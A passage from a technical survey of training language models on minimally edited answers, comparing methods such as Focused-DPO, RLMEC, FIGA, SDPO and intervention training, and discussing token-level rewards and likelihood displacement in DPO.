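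In code, the changed tokens can largely determine whether a program passes its tests. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired correct and incorrect programs that had the same beginning and end. When a model continued from the correct version of the middle, 90% of its programs passed, compared with 3% when it continued from the incorrect version. The shared beginnings and endings had almost no correlation with correctness (0.07 and 0.08). Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs with long shared passages and a large difference in test results, so errors in ordinary code are probably less concentrated than this. Before Focused-DPO training, the model had little or no preference between the two versions despite extensive fine-tuning, so a minimal edit would supply the information it lacked.

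### Imitating the edited text

SFT uses only the corrected answer and trains on every token in it. In the crust example, it raises the probability of aluminium directly, but iron becomes less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. If the model gives each of the nine unchanged words a probability of 0.9, together they contribute 0.95 to the loss, and aluminium contributes 1.61. With 500 unchanged words at the same probability, aluminium would contribute only about 3% of the loss.

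Developers can avoid this dilution by imitating only the tokens that the reviser changed. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on the same data in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They asked Qwen3-32B to solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as using a particular language or avoiding commas. An editor, either a simple program or GPT-5, found the first place where the model broke the instruction and replaced fewer than two tokens on average. The model continued from the corrected text, and the process repeated until all of the reasoning followed the instruction.

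| Training | Follows the trained kinds of instruction | Follows new kinds | Solves olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating all of the edited text | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating only the edited tokens | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Imitating full answers by GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |

The second and third rows use the same texts, so the difference between them comes from the training method. Training on the edited tokens also included a penalty for drifting from the original model on the rest of the text. Without that penalty, the results varied more between runs and transferred less well to new instructions, but they were still better than the results of imitating the whole text.

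GPT-5's answers, which are gold rewrites, taught the model the instructions about as well as the edits did, but the model lost much of its mathematical ability. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and the model's own.

These instructions suit small edits especially well. A few words of Chinese at the start can lead the model to continue in Chinese, so one correction fixes everything after it. Unrelated factual errors would each need a separate correction. After each correction, the model writes the rest of the text again, whereas a human editor would leave it as it was.

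### Corrected image descriptions

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested their argument on Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. Like other models of the time, it often hallucinated, describing things that weren't in the picture. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in about 1,400 of its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

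To train on these pairs, they used a version of DPO that gives corrected segments more weight. It replaces an answer's log-probability with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_u$ is the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is the extra weight, which they set to 5. In the crust example, aluminium's share of the weight would rise from a tenth to 5/14, or 36%. Dividing by $N$ stops longer answers from getting higher scores. But if a correction is longer or shorter than the text it replaces, $N$ differs between the two answers, and the shared prefix no longer cancels exactly.

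Human annotators checked the trained model's answers to 146 questions about images. They found a hallucinated object in 21.9% of the answers, down from 33.6%, which is the relative fall of 34.8% reported in the paper's abstract. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated objects | Any hallucination |
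|---|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset, no corrections | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| Corrections with weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

About half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of short questions about images with human answers. Because that step did not reduce hallucinated objects, the reduction in them seems to come from the corrections.

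The extra weight on corrected segments made little difference. The gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers out of 146, and plain DPO did better on numbers. This isn't surprising, since the prefix already cancels in plain DPO and the weighting can only shift the balance between the changed tokens and the text after them. Too much weight can even lower performance. When Zhang and colleagues tried different weights on the changed part of a program, the score on a coding benchmark was 87.2% with no extra weight, 87.8% with a weight of 2, and 76.8% with a weight of 5.

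Yu and colleagues also compared their corrections with 2,200 pairs that annotators had ranked but not corrected. Training on 200 corrections brought the hallucination rate about as low as training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. They attribute this to clearer labels and more direct feedback on the hallucinated segments. But the ranked pairs came from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, so the annotators were different, and the questions and the model that wrote the answers probably were too. The corrections were to Muffin's own answers, which may itself have been an advantage.

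They also tried longer descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model. After fine-tuning on 1,200 of these, their model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but 75.3% of its answers contained a hallucination, slightly more than before any of this training. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to give more detail than it could recognize in the images. This result doesn't isolate the effect of edits versus rewrites, because the author, the level of detail and the training method also changed.

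Other projects have used models instead of human correctors. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two, HA-DPO and OPA-DPO, which use GPT-4 and GPT-4V.

The weighting has had clearer success in *TD-DPO*, in which Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for therapeutic dialogues with autistic children. In these dialogues, a model shouldn't agree with a child's wrong answer just to be pleasant. They raised the weight of changed tokens and lowered that of shared ones, but only in the rejected answer. On 182 test dialogues, GPT-4.1 judged 78.6% of one model's answers acceptable after plain DPO and 88.5% after the weighted version, a difference of 18 answers. Two other models also improved. The paper calls its training pairs minimal edits, but the answers were very short and the two in each pair were on average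 only 37% similar, so many of the edits replaced most of the answer.

### Measuring how much of a difference is useful

If the argument is right, a good pair has a large difference in quality and a small difference in text. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned this into a number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

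$r_\Delta$ is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the two answers in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives them before training. The numerator estimates how much of the difference between the answers is desirable, and the denominator estimates the total difference.

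Suppose a reward model scores both corrections of the crust answer one point above the draft, which makes the numerator 0.23 for both. For the minimal edit, the edit distance is 1 if each word is one token, and the log-probabilities differ by $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or 1.1, so DCRM is 0.23/3.1, or about 0.075. For the gold rewrite, the edit distance is 9. If the log-probabilities differ by 5, DCRM is 0.23/15, or about 0.015, which is about a fifth of the minimal edit's score for the same improvement.

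Huang and Goyal, however, built their datasets from 60,000 prompts using only answers that models had written separately, so they didn't test edited answers. Three of their datasets for training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat show the pattern. The last column gives the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. That rate was 12.6% before training.

| How the pairs were made | Edit distance | DCRM (rescaled) | Win rate after training |
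|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own answers, a reward model picks the better | 427 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| One answer by Gemma and one by Mistral, a reward model picks the better | 542 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| The same Gemma and Mistral answers, Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The last two datasets contain the same texts and differ only in which answer counts as better. The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of pairs, so always choosing Gemma's answer flips the label in about 30%. It also means that the answer labeled better is always in Gemma's style. The model trained on these pairs started using more emojis and bold text, as Gemma does. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found that when all pairs come from one fixed strong model and one fixed weak model, the answers differ systematically in ways other than quality, and that using a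 larger pool of models reduces these differences.

Across all the trained models, the correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. DCRM was only slightly more informative than its parts. On AlpacaEval, the correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. The datasets with the highest DCRM also tended to contain the trained model's own answers, which may improve results for reasons unrelated to DCRM.

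Selecting pairs by DCRM gives a more direct test. The usual method samples several answers to a prompt and pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest. Huang and Goyal instead computed DCRM for every possible pair and kept the pair with the highest score. With LLaMA-2's own answers, this changed almost nothing, probably because the answers were already similar. With LLaMA-3.2-1B's own answers, the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. With answers from Gemma and Mistral, LLaMA-3.2's win rate was 24.5% when pairs were selected by DCRM and 21.7% when they were selected by largest reward margin.

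Selecting the pairs with the smallest distance, regardless of reward, gave LLaMA-2 a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full formula. When two answers are nearly identical, neither may be better, and the model then learns little from the pair. Dropping edit distance from the formula while keeping the other two parts raised the win rate to 24.0%, although the result on Arena-Hard got worse. These experiments support choosing pairs with a high ratio of useful difference to total difference, but they don't show that a short edit distance is valuable in itself.

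A small difference in quality can be a problem too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided a commonly used preference dataset into three parts by the gap between the two answers' ratings, and the pairs with the smallest gaps gave the worst results. The paper suggests that nearly identical answers may produce unstable gradients. But it grouped the pairs by rating gap, not by how much text they shared, and a one-word edit that corrects a serious error can have a large rating gap.

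Some evidence also suggests that the intended difference matters less than the argument assumes. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs of solutions to math problems, in all four combinations of right and wrong. Pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one worked best. Pairs with two wrong answers worked worst, but they still improved the model and scored only 1.1 points lower. Some of the differences that the three-part split would count as bias or random variation may therefore teach the model something useful, and a minimal edit removes those too.

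## Rewards for individual tokens learned from edits

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers that nobody has edited, so developers need a way to estimate which words an editor would have changed. Working out which parts of an answer made it good or bad is called credit assignment. A token-level reward scores each token instead of the whole answer, and edits are a natural source of these scores because they show where a reviser thought the answer went wrong.

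### An average of token rewards

Xu and colleagues trained a token-level reward model on edits made by Claude 2. They took pairs of answers from AlpacaFarm, an environment for comparing training methods. They discarded the better answer in each pair and had Claude edit the worse one. They asked Claude to make the answer more helpful and stressed that most of the text should stay the same.

The reward model gives token $t$ a reward $r_t$ that depends on the prompt and on the text up to that token. The reward for an answer of $T$ tokens is the average:

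$$R(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(R(y_w)-R(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the edited answer and $y_l$ is the draft. Nothing in this loss indicates which tokens changed. That information comes from the overlap between the two texts, which becomes visible if we write $U_0$ for the unchanged tokens and $U_1$ for the changed ones:

$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\Big)\sum_{t\in U_0} r_t+\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^{w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^{l}$$

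This expression assumes that an unchanged token has the same reward in both answers. If the answers are also equally long, the first term is zero and only the changed tokens affect the margin. The crust answer and its minimal edit both have ten words. If each word is one token, the margin is the reward for "aluminium" minus the reward for "iron", divided by ten. The loss can then fall only if the difference between those two rewards grows.

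Because of the division by length, aluminium must score 20 points more than iron for the reward model to be 88% confident in this edit. In a 200-word answer with one changed word, the gap would have to be 400 points.

Both assumptions often fail. A token's reward depends on the text before it, so the rewards for unchanged tokens are certain to match only up to the first change. The lengths usually differ too. All four sample edits in the paper lengthen the answer, and one takes an explanation of machine learning from 89 words to 138. In that case the first term doesn't vanish, and the reward model can widen the margin by giving low rewards to words that Claude didn't change. A reward of −1 for each of the shared words would add about 0.3 to the margin. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating rewards works.

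They trained the language model with PPO, which normally receives the reward at the last token of an answer. They gave every token its own reward and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This version reached its best performance in two hours, compared with four for standard PPO.

The evaluation compared the trained models' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. PPO with ordinary preference pairs won 46.5% of comparisons. With edited pairs, it won 51.2% using one reward per answer and 51.6% using token-level rewards. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the 0.4-point gain from token-level rewards could easily be chance. If the margins are standard errors, the 4.7-point gain from edited data is also slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. The 46.5% comes from the earlier AlpacaFarm paper, not a new run, so other details of training or judging may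 differ. Claude models did both the editing and the judging, which could favour a model that has learned to write like Claude.

The reward model trained on edits picked the better answer in 85.2% of test pairs, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original pairs. Xu and colleagues describe the test pairs only as "the evaluation set" and don't specify whether Claude had edited them. If it had, the model trained on edits had already seen this kind of comparison in training, and might have done well by choosing the longer answer or recognising Claude's style. If the pairs were unedited, the result would be much more impressive, because that model would have beaten the other on the kind of data the other was trained on. In both cases, the test compares only the scores of whole answers, so it doesn't establish that the model gave low rewards to the incorrect words.

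### Probabilities from a model that repairs solutions

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, took token rewards from a model that repairs faulty solutions. Their method, RLMEC, needs problems with known solutions. The language model attempts them, and Claude 2 receives each wrong attempt with the question and a correct solution. Claude identifies the first wrong step and rewrites the solution from there with as few changes as possible, following handmade examples. A separate repair model learns to do the same from Claude's output.

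The repair model then reads a new solution one token at a time, and the probability it gives each token becomes that token's reward. Suppose the solution contains "7 × 8 = 54". A model that repairs with few changes would copy "7 × 8 =" and replace 54, so it gives high probabilities to the tokens it would copy and a low one to 54. The edits need to be minimal because a model trained to write gold rewrites would often use different words throughout, and would give low probabilities to correct text as well.

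The reward for token $t_j$ in an attempted solution $\hat s$ is

$$R_j=\text{clip}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(t_j\mid q,s,\hat s,t_{<j})-0.5,\;\alpha,\;\beta\big)$$

$P_{\text{RM}}$ is the repair model's probability, $q$ is the question and $s$ is the known correct solution. Clipping replaces values below $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ and values above $\beta$ with $\beta$. These limits are −0.1 and 0 for wrong solutions and 0 and 0.5 for correct ones, so tokens can be penalized only in wrong solutions and rewarded only in correct ones.

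| Repair model's probability | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.10 | 0 |

The 0.5 cutoff is crude. A correct word might have a probability of only 0.3 because other wordings would work equally well, yet in a wrong solution it would get the same penalty as a clear mistake.

Besides these rewards, RLMEC has an imitation term. The repair model writes out a corrected solution $\tilde s$, and the language model learns to produce it from the question alone, with the loss

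$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}}=-\sum_{t_j\in\tilde s} w_j\,\log P_\theta(t_j\mid q,t_{<j})$$

An edit-distance algorithm finds the tokens that the repair replaced or added. These tokens have the weight $w_j=\gamma$, and the others have the reduced weight $\phi\gamma$.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a model with 13 billion parameters. ECQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense, ARC is a multiple-choice test of science, and GSM8k consists of arithmetic word problems. The last column is the mathematics part of a broader exam. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

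| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLMEC | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Without token-level supervision or reinforcement learning | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

With token-level supervision, the model answered 15 more of ECQA's 2,194 questions correctly, but three fewer of GSM8k's 1,319. Imitation alone produced at least half of the improvement on every test. Token rewards without imitation left the model worse than before on all four tests, and its arithmetic accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible solutions, which makes correct ones hard to find from rewards alone.

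Ordinary fine-tuning on the repaired solutions also sometimes came close to the full method, RLMEC. Averaged over four mathematics tests, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 38.12 with fine-tuning and 38.23 with RLMEC. The gap was wider for the larger model, which scored 42.96 and 44.31. RLMEC therefore provides stronger evidence that imitating repaired solutions helps than that token rewards do.

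### Weighting the changed tokens directly

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, built edits directly into the training loss. They used an existing reward model to select training examples, but not to score tokens. In their method, FIGA, ChatGPT revises a weaker model's answer while consulting a good reference answer, and an edit-distance algorithm sorts the tokens into added, removed and kept. Replaced tokens count as removed from the draft and added to the revision. The loss is

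$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\sum_{\text{added}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})-\gamma\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+\beta\sum_{\text{removed}}\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

where $\tilde y$ is the revision and $\hat y$ is the draft. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0, so kept tokens have no direct effect. In the crust example, training raises the probability of aluminium and, with half the weight, lowers that of iron.

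The last term falls without limit as a removed token's probability approaches zero, and it pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. Guo and colleagues therefore penalised a removed token only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. This threshold and their other choices had large effects on the average score across seven measures, which include a reward model's score, general knowledge, truthfulness and social bias.

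| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| No penalty for removed tokens | 34.2 |
| Kept tokens weighted at 0.3 | 33.0 |
| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 |
| Penalty for every removed token | 28.1 |

The reference answers are gold rewrites. A reward model scored them well above the revisions, 3.94 against 1.78, but training on them gave a worse result. One possible reason is that turning the draft into a reference answer took about 76 edits, compared with 39 for a revision. Many of those edits would reflect a different choice of words, but FIGA treats each one as the correction of a fault. Guo and colleagues also think the references were too far from the model's usual way of writing.

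TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, accounts for more than half of the gap between revisions and references, and for all of the 0.7 points gained from the penalty. FIGA also did badly when Chen and colleagues tried it on question answering, where their 13-billion-parameter model's average fell from 64.7% to 55.2%.

### Errors marked but not corrected

Annotators can also locate errors by marking them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark irrelevant or repetitive text in long answers to factual questions, then false or unverifiable statements, and note whether the answer as a whole lacked information. The annotators also wrote corrected answers, but the reward models for relevance and factual accuracy learned only from the marks.

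Two annotators often disagreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore scored larger units than tokens. One reward model gives each clause +1 or −1 for relevance, another does the same for the accuracy of each sentence, and a third scores completeness once at the end. PPO receives these at the last token of each segment:

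$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the position where that segment ends, and $w_k$ is the reward model's weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model.

The reward models predicted relevance correctly for 69.6% of clauses and accuracy correctly for 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences, perhaps because a specific question is easier to judge. Marking an answer and comparing answers each took about six minutes, while writing a good answer took about 15.

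In a comparison of 200 answers, annotators preferred the model trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The reward models also had competing effects. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied from its source passages.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of where the reward falls. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. One version received a reward for the whole text. The other received, after each sentence, the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

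$$r_j=\text{Tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-\text{Tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

When these rewards are added up over a text, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The information is therefore nearly the same but arrives earlier. Across three runs, the average of the worst toxicity score in four attempts fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. This is stronger evidence for fine-grained rewards than the small gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment, though toxicity is easy to locate and the detector that supplied the rewards also measured the result.

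### Rescoring an answer after feedback

These methods from 2023 and 2024 used a stronger model, a separate detector or human annotators to find the faults. Several projects in 2026 instead use the model being trained. In self-distillation, the model rescores its own answer after receiving information it didn't have when it wrote the answer. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives correct answers, test cases and compiler errors as examples.

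Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a version called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers $y$ to a question $x$.
2. A program or another judge returns feedback $f$ on each answer, such as an error message. If one of the model's other attempts succeeded, the feedback also includes that solution.
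3. The same model, now with $x$ and $f$ in its prompt, reads through the original answer and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without feedback towards its probabilities with feedback.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]$$

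Training treats the second distribution, called the self-teacher, as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. The gradient has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each token has an "advantage" that determines whether its probability rises or falls. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. SDPO gives a possible token $v$ at position $t$ the advantage

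$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the feedback on the crust answer is that iron is only the fourth most abundant element. After "silicon and", the model originally gave iron a probability of 0.6 and aluminium 0.2. With the feedback, it gives iron 0.05 and aluminium 0.8. Iron's advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.6)$, or −2.5, and aluminium's is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.4. Aluminium becomes more likely even though it never appeared in the answer. If the feedback doesn't change the probabilities of the first nine words, their advantages are zero.

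SDPO thus gets something like a minimal edit without anyone writing one. It also avoids RLMEC's problem of penalizing correct words that have several good alternatives. A word whose probability is 0.3 both before and after the feedback has an advantage of zero.

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and Qwen3-8B writes one. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rescores its code, the probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range.

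Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using some of each problem's tests for feedback and the full set for evaluation. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. To find out how much of the gain came from token-level credit, they averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so every token in an answer got the same advantage. This version did worse than full SDPO but clearly beat GRPO, so some of the gain comes from richer feedback and some from assigning credit to individual tokens.

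They also fine-tuned the model on successful answers that it had written with access to the feedback. Training on these new answers, which are a kind of full rewrite, brought accuracy to 42.7%, about six points lower than rescoring the original answers did.

Accuracy depended on what the feedback contained. In a shorter run, it was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with a successful solution alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the original answer to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%. When the self-teacher wrote new answers and could see the original, 30% of them produced the same output as the original, compared with 10% when it could not. Human revisers also tend to anchor on a draft.

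SDPO gained little over GRPO on small models and did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters, probably because small models use feedback poorly. The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it was the latest version of the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but most of that lead came from one model's chemistry results. GRPO did better on biology with both models tested.

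### When the rescored tokens are misleading

A change in a token's probability isn't the same as a change in the chance of a correct answer. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, show when the two agree. Let $q_1(v\mid s)$ be the probability of token $v$ after text $s$ in answers that will turn out correct, and $q_0(v\mid s)$ the same for answers that will turn out wrong. Bayes' rule gives

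$$\log\frac{q_1(v\mid s)}{q_0(v\mid s)}=\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}\mid s,v)-\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}\mid s)$$

where $\text{logit}\,p=\log(p/(1-p))$. The left side is then an ideal token reward, because it is higher for tokens that make success more likely. But a model with a hint in its prompt doesn't necessarily produce these probabilities. It may favour the hint's wording or its particular method, and give a low score to a correct solution that takes another route.

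Nguyen and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For each attempt, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was the difference between its log-probability with the helpful explanation in context and with the wrong one. They averaged the scores over each attempt, and correct attempts scored higher than wrong ones 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Five ways of training with these scores gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with only right-or-wrong rewards. The 10% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next received between 57% and 71% of the total credit.

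For Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with SDPO and the correct answer as the hint, correct attempts scored higher 81% to 92% of the time, and training improved accuracy by 26.8% to 28.0%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this check before any training. Failing it is a useful warning sign but doesn't rule out successful training, since scores could rank the alternatives at each position correctly and still have averages that vary for unrelated reasons. The two cases differ in model, subject and type of hint, so it is unclear which of these made the scores fail.

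One response is to keep the right-or-wrong reward and use the token scores only to adjust it. *GEAR* (2026) does this by weighting the tokens based on the gap between the model's probabilities with and without the correct answer.

Another approach is to teach the model to revise first. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) collected about 6,000 cases in which a model revised its own attempt and got a correct result, and fine-tuned the model on the attempts together with the revisions. The fine-tuned model then served as the self-teacher, and the only feedback it received was its attempt and a note on whether the attempt was right. Across eight mathematics and coding tests, fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 7.8 points, and the token-level stage added another 2.7. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the gains were 9.2 and 1.2 points. As with RLMEC, imitating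 corrected solutions brought most of the improvement, but the token-level stage also cut the length of answers roughly in half.

### Correcting the first wrong step

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit edits but no token rewards. In its method, intervention training, a model that has failed a mathematics problem compares its solution with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement for only that step. The method targets the first error because later ones often follow from it. The replacements were usually under 200 tokens, in solutions that averaged nearly 7,000.

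They first tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing from the replacement instead of the wrong step raised the model's success rate on new attempts from 0.07% to 1.56%, and the number of problems it solved at least once from 29 to 80. Without the reference solution, the replacements yielded a success rate of only 0.17%, so the model needed a correct answer to find its mistakes reliably.

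Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the original text up to the error followed by only the replacement, and continued with GRPO. On 235 test problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once. It solved 162 if fine-tuning covered only the replacement, and 111 if it also covered the rest of the corrected solution. The benefit of including the original text contrasts with Yakovleva and colleagues' finding that imitating only the edited tokens works better. This may be because a replacement step in a long proof is useful only if the model reaches the same point again, whereas a correction to the language of the reasoning applies almost anywhere.

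The next table compares the sources the model learned from before GRPO. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems, and the last column gives the mean score across that test and three other mathematics benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | IMO-AnswerBench | Mean of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| One-step replacements | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| The model's rewrites of whole solutions | 15.5 | 28.7 |
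| Reference solutions | 11.6 | 21.2 |

The paper's own average also includes the training problems, which increases the lead over plain GRPO from 3.0 points to 5.5. On 40 problems selected from IMO-AnswerBench, the lead is only 2.2 points. The gap between one-step replacements and full rewrites is much larger, at 10 points, but the length of the edit may not explain all of it. The rewrites were complete solutions, while the one-step texts stopped at the correction, and Yang and colleagues had already found that including the rest of the solution did harm.

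## Why preference training can fail on nearly identical answers

A minimal edit gives a model a clear contrast, but training on it with DPO can make the correct answer less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so training can lower the loss by reducing both probabilities, as long as the incorrect answer's falls by a larger factor. Several researchers think this is more likely when the two answers are similar, but they measure similarity in different ways.

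### A wider gap with both answers less likely

The first two rows of this table give the probabilities after "silicon and" from the earlier crust example, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The last row is another possible result of the same training.

| | Aluminium | Iron | Everything else | Gap widens by | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.640 |
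| Unintended result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.640 |

In the last row, aluminium's log-probability changes by $\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or −0.69, and iron's by $\ln(0.1/0.6)$, or −1.79. These changes differ by 1.10, as in the intended result, because in both cases iron goes from three times as likely as aluminium to equally likely. DPO's loss is therefore the same, even though the model now names another element 80% of the time. The reference model doesn't prevent this, since DPO uses it only as the baseline for measuring each answer's change.

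Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even though the loss is also falling. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as one with the American spelling "aluminum", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They point out that DPO often improves models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

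The chosen answer's probability may fall only late in training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar reversal on held-out pairs. They also found that GPT-4-turbo's revisions could remain less likely than the original drafts after training, because the revisions were much less likely to begin with and DPO's loss depends only on their gain relative to the drafts.

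### The text after the edit

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked the problem to pairs with a small edit distance. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues used the same assumptions to calculate how one DPO step changes the probability of each token in the chosen answer when the two answers have equal length and differ in one token in the middle. Tokens before the edit keep their probability, the corrected token becomes more likely, and the shared tokens after it become less likely.

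When two answers differ by one word, DPO raises the probability of each later shared token after the correct word and lowers the probability of the same token after the incorrect word. The two contexts are nearly the same, so these updates mostly cancel. Pal and colleagues assume that a shared token is at least as likely after the correct word as after the incorrect one. Under this assumption, the downward update is stronger because less likely tokens have steeper gradients.

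Suppose a shared token has probability $p$ in the chosen answer and $q$ in the rejected one, and the model is considering only one alternative to it. Yuan and colleagues' formula for the change in the token's log-probability then simplifies to

$$-2(1-p)(p-q)$$

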